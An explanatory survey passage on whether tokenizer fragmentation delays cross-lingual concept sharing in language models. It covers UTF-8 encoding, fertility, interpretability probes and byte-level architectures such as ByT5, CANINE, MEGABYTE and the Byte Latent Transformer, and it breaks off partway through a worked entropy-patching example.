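# Byte-level and tokenizer-free language models as a test of whether text fragmentation limits concept sharing across languages

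## Text fragmentation and how researchers locate a concept in a network

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. In most such models, a separate program called the tokenizer first cuts each sentence into tokens, which are units from a fixed list. The network then processes these tokens, rather than individual letters, in a series of steps called layers. Most tokenizers cut English into few tokens and many other languages into several times as many. This uneven splitting, known as fragmentation, raises the question of whether a model needs more layers to form a meaning shared across languages when the text is split into more tokens.

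In this line of research, a concept is a meaning or grammatical property that a model represents internally, such as "water" or "plural". Concept sharing is the use of the same internal representation for the same concept in different languages. Text fragmentation might limit this sharing because a network has to combine the pieces of a word before it can represent what the word means, and it has a fixed number of layers for everything it does. In the layers where it is still assembling a Hindi word, the model would not yet be using what it has learned from English to process that word.

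### From characters to tokens

The Unicode standard assigns every character a number, called its code point. An encoding turns code points into the bytes that a computer stores, each of which has eight bits and can take 256 values. Nearly every web page uses the encoding UTF-8, which Yergeau (2003) specifies as an internet standard in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*.

UTF-8 encodes each character in one to four bytes, depending only on the size of its code point. Code points up to 127, which include all the unaccented Latin letters, take one byte. Those from 128 to 2,047, such as Cyrillic and Arabic letters, take two. Those from 2,048 to 65,535, which include Devanagari (the script of Hindi) and the common Chinese characters, take three. Higher code points take four. The Chinese character for water, 水, has code point 27,700, so it takes three bytes, E6 B0 B4 in hexadecimal.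 The first byte begins with the bits 1110, which mark a three-byte sequence, and the other two each begin with 10.

Four words for "water" come out at quite different lengths:

| Word | Language | Characters | UTF-8 bytes | One possible subword split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | English | 5 | 5 | water (1 token) |
| вода | Russian | 4 | 8 | во + да (2 tokens) |
| पानी | Hindi | 4 | 12 | प + ा + न + ी (4 tokens) |
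| 水 | Chinese | 1 | 3 | 水 (1 token) |

A Hindi reader sees two syllables in पानी, each a consonant with a vowel sign attached, but Unicode encodes each vowel sign as a separate character. The last column uses a tokenizer invented for illustration. Real tokenizers differ, and a recent one may well keep each of the four words as a single token.

A tokenizer's subword vocabulary is a fixed list of common words, word fragments and single characters. It is usually built with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes, merges the most frequent adjacent pair in the training text into a new entry, and repeats until the list is full. Because that text is mostly in English and other Latin-script languages, most of the merged entries come from those languages. When a character is missing from the vocabulary, many tokenizers split it into its bytes, so 水 could become three tokens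 instead of one.

Researchers usually measure fragmentation by fertility, the average number of tokens a tokenizer produces per word. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020) gives the minimum as 1, which a tokenizer reaches when its vocabulary contains every word in the text. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) compared seven tokenizers, with vocabularies from 50,257 entries (GPT-2, from 2019) to 262,145 (Gemma 3, from 2025). The tokenizer of OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 1.3 on English and 1.7 on German, while GPT-2's scored 7.5 on Hindi. Newer vocabularies split Hindi much less. An average Hindi token covers 1.7 bytes in GPT-2 and 9.3 in Gemma 3. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico also shows a Russian text that takes 28 tokens in GPT-4 and 14 in GPT-5.

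Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is a rough measure. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) objects that an average hides over-fragmentation. Fertility also depends on how a word is defined. Chinese and Thai do not put spaces between words, so Gubler measures tokens per character for them, and Gemma 3's 0.37 tokens per Thai character cannot be compared with 1.3 tokens per English word. Gubler therefore recommends comparing tokenizers within one language rather than comparing languages with one another.

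Researchers can compare fragmentation across languages without defining a word by counting the tokens in translations of the same sentences. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) did this for 111 languages in *Defragmenting Language Models*, using the tokenizer of Qwen3, a 2025 model. Odia, a language of eastern India, needed about ten times as many tokens as English for the same content, despite a similar number of characters. Hindi needed more than four times as many. A language's script predicted this ratio better than the amount of data available in the language, and many low-resource languages in Latin script had much lower ratios than Hindi. Larger vocabularies have therefore reduced fragmentation but not eliminated it.

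Bytes have an inequality of their own. Arnett, Chang and Bergen (2024), in *A Bit of a Problem*, define the byte premium of language A relative to language B over texts with the same content:

$$BP_{A/B} = \frac{\text{Bytes}_A}{\text{Bytes}_B}$$

Relative to English, the byte premium is 2.37 for Hindi and 1.82 for Russian. The premium depends on both how many bytes each character takes and how many characters a language needs. For example, 水 takes three bytes, so it is shorter than the five-byte "water".

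### How a network puts a word back together

Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, its embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of identically structured layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward step then transforms the information at each position. Each step adds its results to the position's list of numbers, which then passes to the next layer. Llama 2-7B, a model from Meta that several of the studies below use, has 32 layers and keeps 4,096 numbers for each position.

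A position's hidden state, or internal representation, is its list of numbers after a given layer. Researchers locate a concept by finding the layer and the pattern of numbers in which it appears. The depth of emergence is the first layer at which they can read the concept out, expressed as a layer number or a share of the network's total depth.

Early layers seem to do much of the assembly of tokens into words. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces this idea to Elhage and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that a model's first layers map words of several tokens to one "semantic representation" and called the process detokenization. Testing the proposal requires examining the model's internals, most simply with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from the frozen model's hidden states.

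Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, built a probe to tell words from nonwords. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens each and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping first tokens first and last tokens last. Their classifier labelled the last token's hidden state in Llama 2-7B according to its four nearest neighbours. In the first few layers it did little better than guessing. The two groups separated between layers 2 and 6, and accuracy peaked at 89% in layer 13. The same method reached only 61% on the second-to-last token, so the signal depends on the complete word and does not come merely from tokens that often occur together. A probe shows only that a classifier can find the information, not that the model uses it.

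The logit lens, which needs no training, takes a hidden state from a middle layer, treats it as though it came from the last layer, and finds the vocabulary entry it most resembles. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) used it to see at which layer "Paris" appears as the continuation of a sentence about the capital of France. Kaplan and colleagues adapted it to identify the current word instead of the next one. They split single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and tested whether the hidden state at "ts" came to resemble the embedding of "cats". In Llama 2-7B, the share of words for which this happened peaked at more than 80%, around layer 15.

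The lens is less useful for fragmented languages because it can only identify entries in the vocabulary, and a word that always takes several tokens has no entry. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues used a technique called Patchscopes. They inserted the hidden state of the word's last token into a new prompt that instructed the model to repeat a word, then checked whether it produced the whole word. It did so 64% of the time with states from layers 5 to 7. For almost 23% of the words, it failed with states from every layer, which could mean that the model had not assembled those words, or that it had assembled them in a form that does not work as an input. The two techniques also put the peak at quite different depths in the same model, though on different sets of words, so a reported depth of emergence is hard to interpret without knowing which technique was used.

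Mehta and colleagues used the same technique to track how a model combines tokens into words. In their example, the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". "Lay" can be read from the second token in the first layer, and the full name from the last token in the fifth layer. They found this stepwise merging in several languages, including Gujarati.

Unlike these methods, which only read the network's activity, activation patching changes it. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's output from the first run into the second, and looks at what changes. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, applied it to pairs of artificially split English words such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or". They scored each split word by how closely its hidden state near the end of the network matched that of the same word as a single token. "Poor" scored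 0.91 and "error" 0.48. Across thousands of such pairs, they copied the attention output at the second token from the high-scoring word into the low-scoring one. In the second layer (numbered layer 1), this closed 53% of the distance to the high-scoring word's representation. Copying it between ordinary phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat" had about an eighth of the effect.

Ablation removes a component instead, often by setting its output to zero. When Busigin and Pinter ablated the feed-forward step of layer 1, the average match for successful words fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Ablating the same step anywhere past layer 3 had almost no effect. Unlike probes and lenses, both methods give evidence about causes, but only for the inputs and outcome the researcher has chosen. With ablation, some of the damage may also come from the zero itself, because the component may never produce that value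 in normal use.

Busigin and Pinter used patching to test almost directly whether words split into more pieces take more layers to rebuild. They counted a word as largely rebuilt at the layer where copying the state closed 80% of the gap. Words in two pieces reached that point by layer 2 and words in six pieces by layer 6. Going from two pieces to three added about three layers, but each further piece added less than one, because the tokens in the middle of a word pass information along in parallel. The number of layers also depended on how a model encodes word order. Among twelve models, those with rotary encoding, which tracks the relative distance between tokens, needed one to five layers, while those that learn a vector for each absolute position needed five to ten.

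So the model does need more layers to combine more pieces, at least here, though the increase is modest, at four extra layers out of 32. However, these were English words that also exist as single tokens in the model's vocabulary. The method compares each split word with its single token, so it can't test words that a tokenizer always splits, which are most words in a badly fragmented language. The experiment therefore could not show whether the model combines the pieces of a six-piece Hindi word as quickly as those of a common six-piece English word.

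### How to tell that two languages share a meaning

A model that can assemble पानी from fragments may still not represent it as the same concept as "water". The most widely applicable test, translation retrieval, checks whether the hidden state of a Hindi sentence is closer to that of its English translation than to those of other English sentences. The closeness of a model's representations of a sentence and its translation is called alignment, a use of the word unrelated to human values.

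*MEXA* (Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues, 2024) turns the test into a score for each layer. It first represents each sentence as one vector by averaging the sentence's token vectors, weighted by position. Later tokens get more weight because each token in these models draws only on the tokens before it, so later tokens carry more context. In a sentence of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. It then computes the cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly two vectors point the same way, between every sentence in one language and every sentence in the other.

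It would be easier to average the similarities of the true translations and stop there. The trouble is that hidden states in transformers tend to crowd together in a few directions, so that for some languages unrelated sentences look about as similar as translations. MEXA therefore counts only wins. With $c_{ij}(l)$ as the similarity at layer $l$ between sentence $i$ in one language and sentence $j$ in the other, and $n$ sentence pairs, the score is

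$$\mu(l) = \frac{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}{n}, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_{ii}(l) \text{ exceeds every } c_{ij}(l) \text{ and every } c_{ji}(l) \text{ with } j \neq i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $w_i$ records whether pair $i$ wins. A pair scores only if its similarity beats every other value in its row and in its column. Take three Hindi sentences and their English translations, with invented similarities:

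| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi 1 | **0.82** | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Hindi 2 | 0.66 | **0.71** | 0.74 |
| Hindi 3 | 0.55 | 0.63 | **0.79** |

Pair 1 scores 1 because its value, 0.82, is higher than the others in its row and column (0.61, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.55). Pair 2 scores 0 because its value, 0.71, is lower than the 0.74 beside it, so at this layer the Hindi sentence is closer to the wrong English sentence. Pair 3 scores 1 because its value, 0.79, is higher than the largest other value in its row and column, 0.74. The result is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. A plain average of the three translation pairs would have been 0.77 and would not have shown that one of them had failed.

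Three sentences are far too few in practice, since random numbers would produce two or more wins about one time in ten. With 100 sentences, the number Kargaran and colleagues took from each language of their main dataset, the probability of reaching a score of even 0.05 by chance is 0.00016. Across nine models, their scores had an average correlation of 0.90 with performance on reading and knowledge tests in the various languages. Computing MEXA layer by layer also gives a depth of emergence, such as the first layer where the score reaches 0.90, the threshold that von Rad and colleagues use when they vary the subword vocabulary. The score shows that a layer can match sentences to their translations, but it doesn't show which concepts the match depends on, and a proper name that appears in both sentences might be enough.

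To find individual concepts, researchers take hidden states apart. Single numbers are of little use for this, because one number usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

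Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a direction, or feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active. For most features, $f_i$ is zero. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the part the sum does not capture. Ideally, a feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as plural nouns.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence of this kind for shared grammar, in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They studied two subword models of similar size: Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, built for 23 languages. For each of those languages and each grammatical property, they trained a probe on the hidden states of layer 16, the middle of the network. They then estimated which 32 autoencoder features most influenced each probe and compared the lists across languages. Up to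 half of the features were the same. One feature ranked among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

The overlap between the lists could still be incidental, so Brinkmann and colleagues ablated the shared features. Removing every feature that served two or more languages reduced the accuracy of the Llama-3 probes to 61%, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64%, so a fairly small set of features carried most of the grammatical information in all these languages. The researchers also forced single features to high or low values while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This was often enough to change one property, such as present tense to past, without affecting others, though some concepts did not change and some outputs became nonsense.

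Brinkmann and colleagues found strong evidence that subword models share grammatical concepts across languages, both in a model trained mainly on English and in one built for many languages. They examined only one layer, so their results can't show how this sharing varies with depth. They also studied grammar, not the meanings of words like "water". This type of autoencoder finds only concepts that the model stores as directions, so failing to find a shared feature would not prove that none exists.

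Cross-layer transcoders extend the idea over the whole depth of a network. An autoencoder rewrites a hidden state at one layer. A transcoder reads the input of the feed-forward step at each layer and learns to reproduce what the feed-forward steps write at that layer and all later ones. If $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the input at layer $\ell$, the features there and the predicted output at layer $\ell'$ are

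$$\mathbf{z}_\ell = \text{ReLU}(\mathbf{W}^{\ell}_{enc}\mathbf{h}_\ell + \mathbf{b}^{\ell}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{m}}_{\ell'} = \sum_{\ell \le \ell'} \mathbf{W}^{\ell \to \ell'}_{dec}\,\mathbf{z}_\ell + \mathbf{b}^{\ell'}_{dec}$$

where the $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ terms are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Since each feature has its own connection to every later layer, a researcher can draw a graph of which features feed which, from the input tokens to the prediction.

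In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and scored each feature by how evenly it was active across the five. Scores ranged from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for a feature active equally often in all five. The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. This pattern held whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training data, and in a model trained without English the average peaked in layers 5 and 6.

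Harrasse and colleagues trained their tokenizer on equal amounts of all five languages, but it still broke many Arabic words into small fragments. In the graphs for Arabic, the first layers, up to layer 3, mostly reassembled words. This is what the suspicion about fragmentation predicts, but the evidence comes from reading individual graphs from small models with a single tokenizer, and a transcoder only approximates the network it describes. Arabic also differs from English in script and word structure, and the study could not separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the number of pieces.

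### Why a model without a vocabulary is a natural test

Nearly all the evidence from subword models has the same problem. Languages whose words a tokenizer splits into many pieces usually also have less training text and a different script. If Hindi meanings form late, any of these could be the reason. To separate these causes, researchers can hold the data fixed and vary the vocabulary, or they can remove the vocabulary.

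A byte-level model has no subword vocabulary. It receives "water" as five units and पानी as twelve, under a rule that does not depend on the mix of languages in any training data. If the subword vocabulary is what holds Hindi back, removing it should bring Hindi closer to English. The ratio of Hindi to English pieces does fall, from four to one in the invented tokenizer above to 2.4 to one in bytes, but the English word, which was a single piece, is now five. Removing the vocabulary therefore makes the languages more equal but also gives the network more pieces to combine in each of them, and any result from a byte-level model mixes the two effects.

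Not all of these methods carry over to byte-level models either. Probes, retrieval scores and autoencoders need only hidden states, so they still work once a researcher has chosen which byte position to read. The logit lens can show only items in the model's vocabulary, which in a byte model are single bytes. It could show E6, the first byte of 水, but thousands of other Chinese characters also begin with that byte.

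## Models with no learned boundaries: ByT5, CANINE and MEGABYTE

ByT5, CANINE and MEGABYTE, published between 2021 and 2023, set the pattern for later models without a subword vocabulary. ByT5 gives every byte its own position in every layer. CANINE shortens the text by merging every four characters, and MEGABYTE by merging every eight bytes. None of the three learns word boundaries, so the groups in CANINE and MEGABYTE depend only on a fixed count and can begin or end inside a word. Each model's design fixes the earliest layer at which the pieces of a word can combine. A trained model may combine them much later, and the only way to find out is to study its hidden states.

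### ByT5 and its deeper encoder

Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) built ByT5 by changing as little as they could in mT5, an existing subword model, so that the two would differ mainly in their input. mT5 covers 101 languages with a vocabulary of 250,000 entries (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020). Both models have two stacks of layers, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the whole input at once, and attention at each position can draw on text before and after it. The decoder then produces the output one unit at a time, using the encoder's final hidden states.

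ByT5 reads text as bytes. Its embedding table has 256 rows for the byte values and three more for special markers. A frequent word in mT5 can have its own embedding, which may already reflect the word's meaning. ByT5 has no word embeddings, so 水 enters as three byte embeddings that many other characters also use. The bytes of a word can first combine in encoder layer 1, where attention connects all positions, including the twelve of पानी. One layer is probably too few to combine them fully. Busigin and Pinter's subword model did not rebuild English words split into six pieces until layer 6, though that model differs from ByT5 in many other ways.

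mT5 and ByT5 both learn by span corruption, in which the model fills in stretches of text that have each been replaced with a marker. The stretches average three tokens in mT5 and 20 bytes in ByT5. Xue and colleagues chose 20 bytes because they expected three bytes, often only part of a word, to be too easy to guess. Twenty bytes cover three or four English words but only six or seven Devanagari characters, so the same setting gives the model a different task in Hindi.

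Without a large vocabulary, ByT5 has parameters to spare. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts in training, and mT5 spends many of them on the embeddings of its tokens and on a second table of the same size for choosing output tokens. Xue and colleagues kept the total the same and moved these parameters into the layers:

| Size | Total parameters | Vocabulary share, mT5 | Vocabulary share, ByT5 | Encoder / decoder layers, mT5 | Encoder / decoder layers, ByT5 |
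|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 million | 85% | 0.3% | 8 / 8 | 12 / 4 |
| Base | 582 million | 66% | 0.1% | 12 / 12 | 18 / 6 |
| Large | 1.23 billion | 42% | 0.06% | 24 / 24 | 36 / 12 |
| XL | 3.74 billion | 27% | 0.04% | 24 / 24 | 36 / 12 |
| XXL | 12.9 billion | 16% | 0.02% | 24 / 24 | 36 / 12 |

ByT5 has as many layers in total as mT5 but puts three quarters of them in the encoder. Xue and colleagues trained smaller versions of ByT5-Large with the 48 layers divided differently between encoder and decoder, and tested them on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering benchmark. Increasing the number of encoder layers from 24 to 36 raised the score from 83.0 to 87.8, even though the model had slightly fewer parameters. The same change raised mT5-Large's score only from 85.3 to 87.1. ByT5 also gained several times as much as mT5 on two other tasks.

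Xue and colleagues suspect that the encoder has to make up for the missing embedding table by learning a "soft lexicon", a mapping from spellings to meanings spread over its layers. The larger gain in ByT5 fits both this explanation and the idea that combining more pieces takes more layers. But the evidence consists of task scores and does not show what the extra layers do, or whether Hindi benefits from them more than English.

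The deeper encoder also complicates comparisons of where concepts form. A concept that appears in layer 9 of ByT5-Base and layer 6 of mT5-Base emerges three layers later in ByT5, but halfway through the encoder in both. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (Dang, Raviv and Galke, 2024) probes the two models layer by layer and describes them as sharing an architecture, although it also mentions ByT5's deeper encoder. The models differ in capacity as well. By the shares in the table, the layers of mT5-Base hold about 200 million parameters and those of ByT5-Base about 580 million. The difference in capacity shrinks as the models get larger and is small at XXL.

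ByT5 also trained on only about a quarter as much text as mT5, because both models used sequences of 1,024 units for the same number of steps and an mT5 token covers 4.1 bytes on average. The average token covers 2.5 bytes in Maltese and 9.0 in Khmer, so switching from tokens to bytes lengthened Khmer sequences far more than Maltese ones.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, looked for the layers where a 28-layer byte transformer with no built-in patches (groups of consecutive bytes processed as one unit) combines the bytes of a word. They had the model copy strings of English words with the spaces removed. In the middle layers, attention concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, and the model drew on the same position for several bytes in a row. They then averaged the hidden states over spans of about four bytes in part of the network. This hurt performance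 on other tasks when the averaging started early in the network. Performance began to recover only when it started at around layer 17 or later, and was close to normal when it covered layers 21 to 27. The same averaging damaged a subword model at almost any depth.

So the byte model had apparently formed its own units, though averaging them before 60% of the way through lost something it needed. The result may not carry over to ByT5. The tested model predicts text from left to right, and its input embeddings already include information about short byte sequences, so some combining takes place before the first layer.

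### CANINE: characters in groups of four

Using characters instead of bytes would shorten the Hindi word from twelve units to four. Xue and colleagues tried this with CharT5, a version of ByT5 with a vocabulary of 47,198 characters. It did worse on all three of their tasks, though the differences were small (87.6 against 87.7 on TyDi QA). One reason they suggest is that the model spends more computation on non-Latin scripts when their text is split into longer byte sequences. If so, the extra pieces partly help the model, contrary to what the fragmentation argument assumes.

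Clark, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *CANINE*, also chose characters, but avoided a character vocabulary by hashing. A hash function turns a code point into a number that looks arbitrary but is always the same for that code point. CANINE applies eight such functions to each character. Each picks one of about 16,000 rows in its own table, and each row holds 96 numbers. The character's embedding is the eight rows joined end to end, 768 numbers in all:

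$$\mathbf{e}_i = \big[\,E_1[h_1(x_i)]\,;\; E_2[h_2(x_i)]\,;\; \dots\,;\; E_8[h_8(x_i)]\,\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is the code point at position $i$, $h_k$ is the $k$-th hash function and $E_k$ is its table. Any Unicode character therefore gets an embedding, even one that never occurred in training. Two characters will sometimes share a row in one table, but they are very unlikely to share rows in all eight.

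The embeddings then pass through a single transformer layer with local attention, in which each character can attend only to characters in the same block of 128. The characters of a word can first combine here, unless the word is split between two blocks. A strided convolution then moves along the sequence in steps of four and computes one vector at each step, reducing 2,048 positions to 512. The main stack of 12 layers processes these 512 positions and accounts for most of the parameters and computation.

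CANINE lengthens the sequence again for tasks that need an output for every character, such as marking where an answer begins and ends. It repeats each of the 512 vectors four times, concatenates each copy with the matching character's vector from the local layer, and passes the result through another convolution and a final transformer layer. For tasks that need one label for the whole text, CANINE skips these steps and uses the main stack's output at the first position.

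The early mixing seems to matter. When Clark and colleagues removed the local layer, scores on the two TyDi QA tasks fell by 1.4 and 2.9 points. Merging six characters at a time instead of four lowered them by 1.9 and 3.6 points. Another variant mixes characters even earlier, by adding hashed embeddings for sequences of up to four characters. This lets all four characters of पानी combine before the first layer, but not all five of "water".

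CANINE has two versions that differ only in training. Both learn to restore hidden stretches of text. CANINE-C hides stretches bounded by spaces and predicts the missing characters one at a time, in shuffled order. In Thai or Chinese, which have no spaces between words, such a stretch can be a whole phrase. CANINE-S hides single subwords and predicts which entry of a subword vocabulary is missing. It never uses this vocabulary to read its input, and Clark and colleagues discard the vocabulary after training, but by then it has shaped the weights. Because CANINE-S has learned to recognise the fragments a tokenizer would have produced, it can't show what a model does without a vocabulary.

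The training target can affect how well a character model performs. Clark and colleagues first tried simply feeding characters instead of tokens into mBERT, a multilingual subword encoder. When the model also predicted characters, its passage-selection score fell from mBERT's 63.2 to 59.5, and training was about ten times slower. When it predicted subwords, it scored 63.8. Shortening the sequence then made the model about seven times faster and produced CANINE-S, which scored 66.0. CANINE-C, which uses no subwords at all, scored 65.7, so the subword target added only 0.3 points to CANINE, compared with 4.3 to the simpler model.

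### MEGABYTE: fixed patches of bytes

Yu, Simig and colleagues (2023) designed MEGABYTE to handle sequences of a million bytes, including images and sound as well as text. It predicts each byte from the bytes before it, as most current language models predict tokens, whereas ByT5 and CANINE have encoders that can also look ahead.

MEGABYTE cuts the text into patches of eight bytes. It looks up 256 numbers for each byte and joins them end to end into a vector of 2,048 numbers per patch. A large transformer, called the global model or trunk, applies attention across these patch vectors. A smaller local model then predicts the eight bytes of the next patch one at a time, using the trunk's output and the bytes of that patch already known. In the version for text, the trunk has 14 layers and 758 million parameters. The local model has 18 layers, each half as wide as the trunk's, and 262 million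 parameters.

Patches make attention much cheaper. In a standard transformer, attention compares every position with every other, so its cost for $T$ bytes grows as $T^2$. With patches of $P$ bytes, the trunk has only $T/P$ positions and its cost grows as $(T/P)^2$. The local model handles $T/P$ separate patches at a cost of $P^2$ each, which comes to $TP$. The total is

$$O\!\left(\frac{T^2}{P^2} + TP\right)$$

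For 8,192 bytes and patches of eight, attention requires about 1.1 million comparisons instead of 67 million. In large models, the feed-forward steps take more computation than attention, and patching reduces this too because the trunk runs once per patch instead of once per byte. By Yu and colleagues' formula, the computation per byte is proportional to the trunk's parameters divided by eight, plus the local model's parameters. At the sizes above, the local model accounts for nearly three quarters of this computation.

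Each patch enters the trunk as one vector containing its bytes side by side, so the first trunk layer can combine the bytes of a word within a patch without attention. If the word continues into the next patch, attention in the same layer can connect the two parts. But the model uses the trunk's output for a patch only to predict later patches, because that output would otherwise reveal the bytes it has to predict. While a word is unfinished within its patch, only the local model can combine the bytes known so far.

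Fixed patches divide the same word differently depending on where it begins. The word "water" fits inside an eight-byte patch if it starts at one of the first four bytes. If it starts later, the patch boundary splits it into "wate" and "r", "wat" and "er", "wa" and "ter", or "w" and "ater". Even when the word fits, its letters occupy different parts of the 2,048 numbers depending on its starting byte, so different weights process them. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have to relearn a word's meaning at each offset.

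Longer words are split across more patches. Averaged over all starting points, a word of $n$ bytes touches $1 + (n-1)/P$ patches of $P$ bytes each. With eight-byte patches, the average is 1.5 for "water" and 2.4 for पानी, which takes 12 bytes and so never fits in one patch. About two-thirds of the patch boundaries inside a Hindi word also split a character, because each character takes three bytes and eight is not a multiple of three.

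Yu and colleagues added convolutions before the patching step so that each byte's vector would reflect its neighbours wherever the boundary fell. At equal computation, this made no difference to predictions on a collection of scientific papers. Either shifting offsets do the model little harm or the convolutions don't solve the problem. The text data were largely English books, papers and program code, so the experiment did not test the scripts that fixed patches split most.

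### The four words for water

The table below shows how many positions each word occupies in the main stack, meaning ByT5's encoder, CANINE's 12-layer stack and MEGABYTE's trunk. The counts are for groups of four characters in CANINE, patches of eight bytes in MEGABYTE, and a word that starts at the beginning of a group or patch (offset 0). Where the count depends on the offset, brackets show the range over all offsets.

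| Word | ByT5 | CANINE | MEGABYTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 5 | 2 | 1 (1 to 2) |
| вода | 8 | 1 (1 to 2) | 1 (1 to 2) |
| पानी | 12 | 1 (1 to 2) | 2 (2 to 3) |
| 水 | 3 | 1 | 1 (1 to 2) |
| Where pieces can first combine | Encoder layer 1 | Local layer before the main stack | Trunk layer 1, or local layer 1 within an unfinished patch |

In CANINE the Hindi word needs no more positions than the Russian one, because each character takes one position regardless of its length in bytes. MEGABYTE's fixed patches shorten text in every language by the same factor, so they leave the byte premium unchanged. Over a whole text, the number of patches is the number of bytes divided by eight, and Hindi still needs about 2.4 times as many as English. The gap looks smaller for the single word, at 2 patches against 1 rather than 12 bytes against 5, because patch counts are rounded up.

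A position that contains a word, or part of one, can also contain neighbouring text. In MEGABYTE, the second patch of पानी contains the last byte of न, the three bytes of the final vowel sign and four bytes of the following text. In CANINE, 水 shares its position with three other characters, which in Chinese may well be two more words. A probe applied to one of these positions therefore reads a mixture, and the word's share of it differs by language.

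### What fixed patches cost

Researchers compare such models in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model uses to encode each byte of new text, where lower is better. With equal training data and computation, MEGABYTE scored 1.000 on a collection of old books in English, and an ordinary byte transformer scored 1.057. Among byte models, patches therefore gave better results for the same computation.

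Fixed patches have done less well than subwords. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (Maliyawala and Lisal, 2026) compares a MEGABYTE-style model with four-byte patches to a subword model trained on the same ten billion bytes in the same order. Both models had the same 26-layer main stack. The patch model needed 4.9% more bits per byte on ordinary text and 9.3% more on program code. The comparison covered only one pair of small models, at about 350 million parameters, and the gap was still shrinking when training ended.

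Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, criticize fixed-stride patching for splitting the same word inconsistently and using as much computation on predictable bytes as on difficult ones. Their model instead starts a new patch where the next byte is hard to predict.

Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues (2026), in *Scratchpad Patching*, point to a different cause, which they call patch lag. Until a patch is complete, the model predicts its bytes using the trunk's output from an earlier patch, and that output becomes more out of date as the patch gets longer. Yu and colleagues had already noticed that MEGABYTE's predictions got worse towards the end of each patch. To reduce the lag, Zheng and colleagues ran the trunk on unfinished patches at points where the next byte was hard to predict, then discarded the results once each patch was complete.

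They tested the method on models of about two billion parameters, using eight English multiple-choice benchmarks. A plain byte model averaged 54.1% and a subword model 55.9%. Fixed patches scored 52.9% at four bytes and 48.0% at sixteen. The temporary updates raised these scores to 56.2% and 54.2% without moving the patch boundaries. Most of the loss therefore came from the delay, and boundaries that ignore words did little harm, although the four-byte model with updates used about twice as much computation per byte as the subword model. These English benchmarks cannot show whether the same holds for Hindi, where the boundaries regularly cut through characters.

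## Models that choose where to divide text: Byte Latent Transformer, H-Net and Bolmo

MEGABYTE divides text into patches of eight bytes regardless of content, but three later designs compute patch boundaries from the text. The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT) starts a patch where the next byte is hard to predict. H-Net learns its boundaries along with the rest of its weights, and Bolmo imitates the boundaries of an existing tokenizer. Like MEGABYTE, all three run a small local model after a large trunk, but they also have a local encoder that processes the bytes first. The encoder matters for concept sharing because it determines how much of a word the model has assembled before the trunk receives it.

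### BLT: boundaries at unpredictable bytes

Pagnoni and colleagues first train a separate small language model on bytes, with 100 million parameters and a view of the last 512 bytes. They use it only to estimate how uncertain the next byte is. If $p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability this model gives to byte value $v$ at position $i$, given all the earlier bytes, then the entropy at that position is

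$$H(x_i) = -\sum_{v=0}^{255} p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})\,\log_2 p_e(x_i = v \mid x_{<i})$$

The entropy is 0 bits when one value is certain, 1 bit when two values are equally likely, and 8 bits when all 256 are. Pagnoni and colleagues tried two rules for starting a new patch at byte $t$, one based on a global threshold and one based on a rise over the previous byte:

$$H(x_t) > \theta_g \qquad\qquad H(x_t) - H(x_{t-1}) > \theta_r$$

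A higher threshold gives fewer and longer patches, so they can set the average patch size to whatever they want. Here are both rules applied to "cold water", with invented entropies:

| Byte | c | o | l | d | space | w | a | t | e | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (bits) | 4.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Change from previous byte | – | −1.8 | −0.7 | −0.9 | +0.2 | +2.3 | −1.4 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
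| Global threshold of 2.0 | start | start | | | | start | | | | |
| Rise of more than 1.0 | start | | | | | start | | | | |

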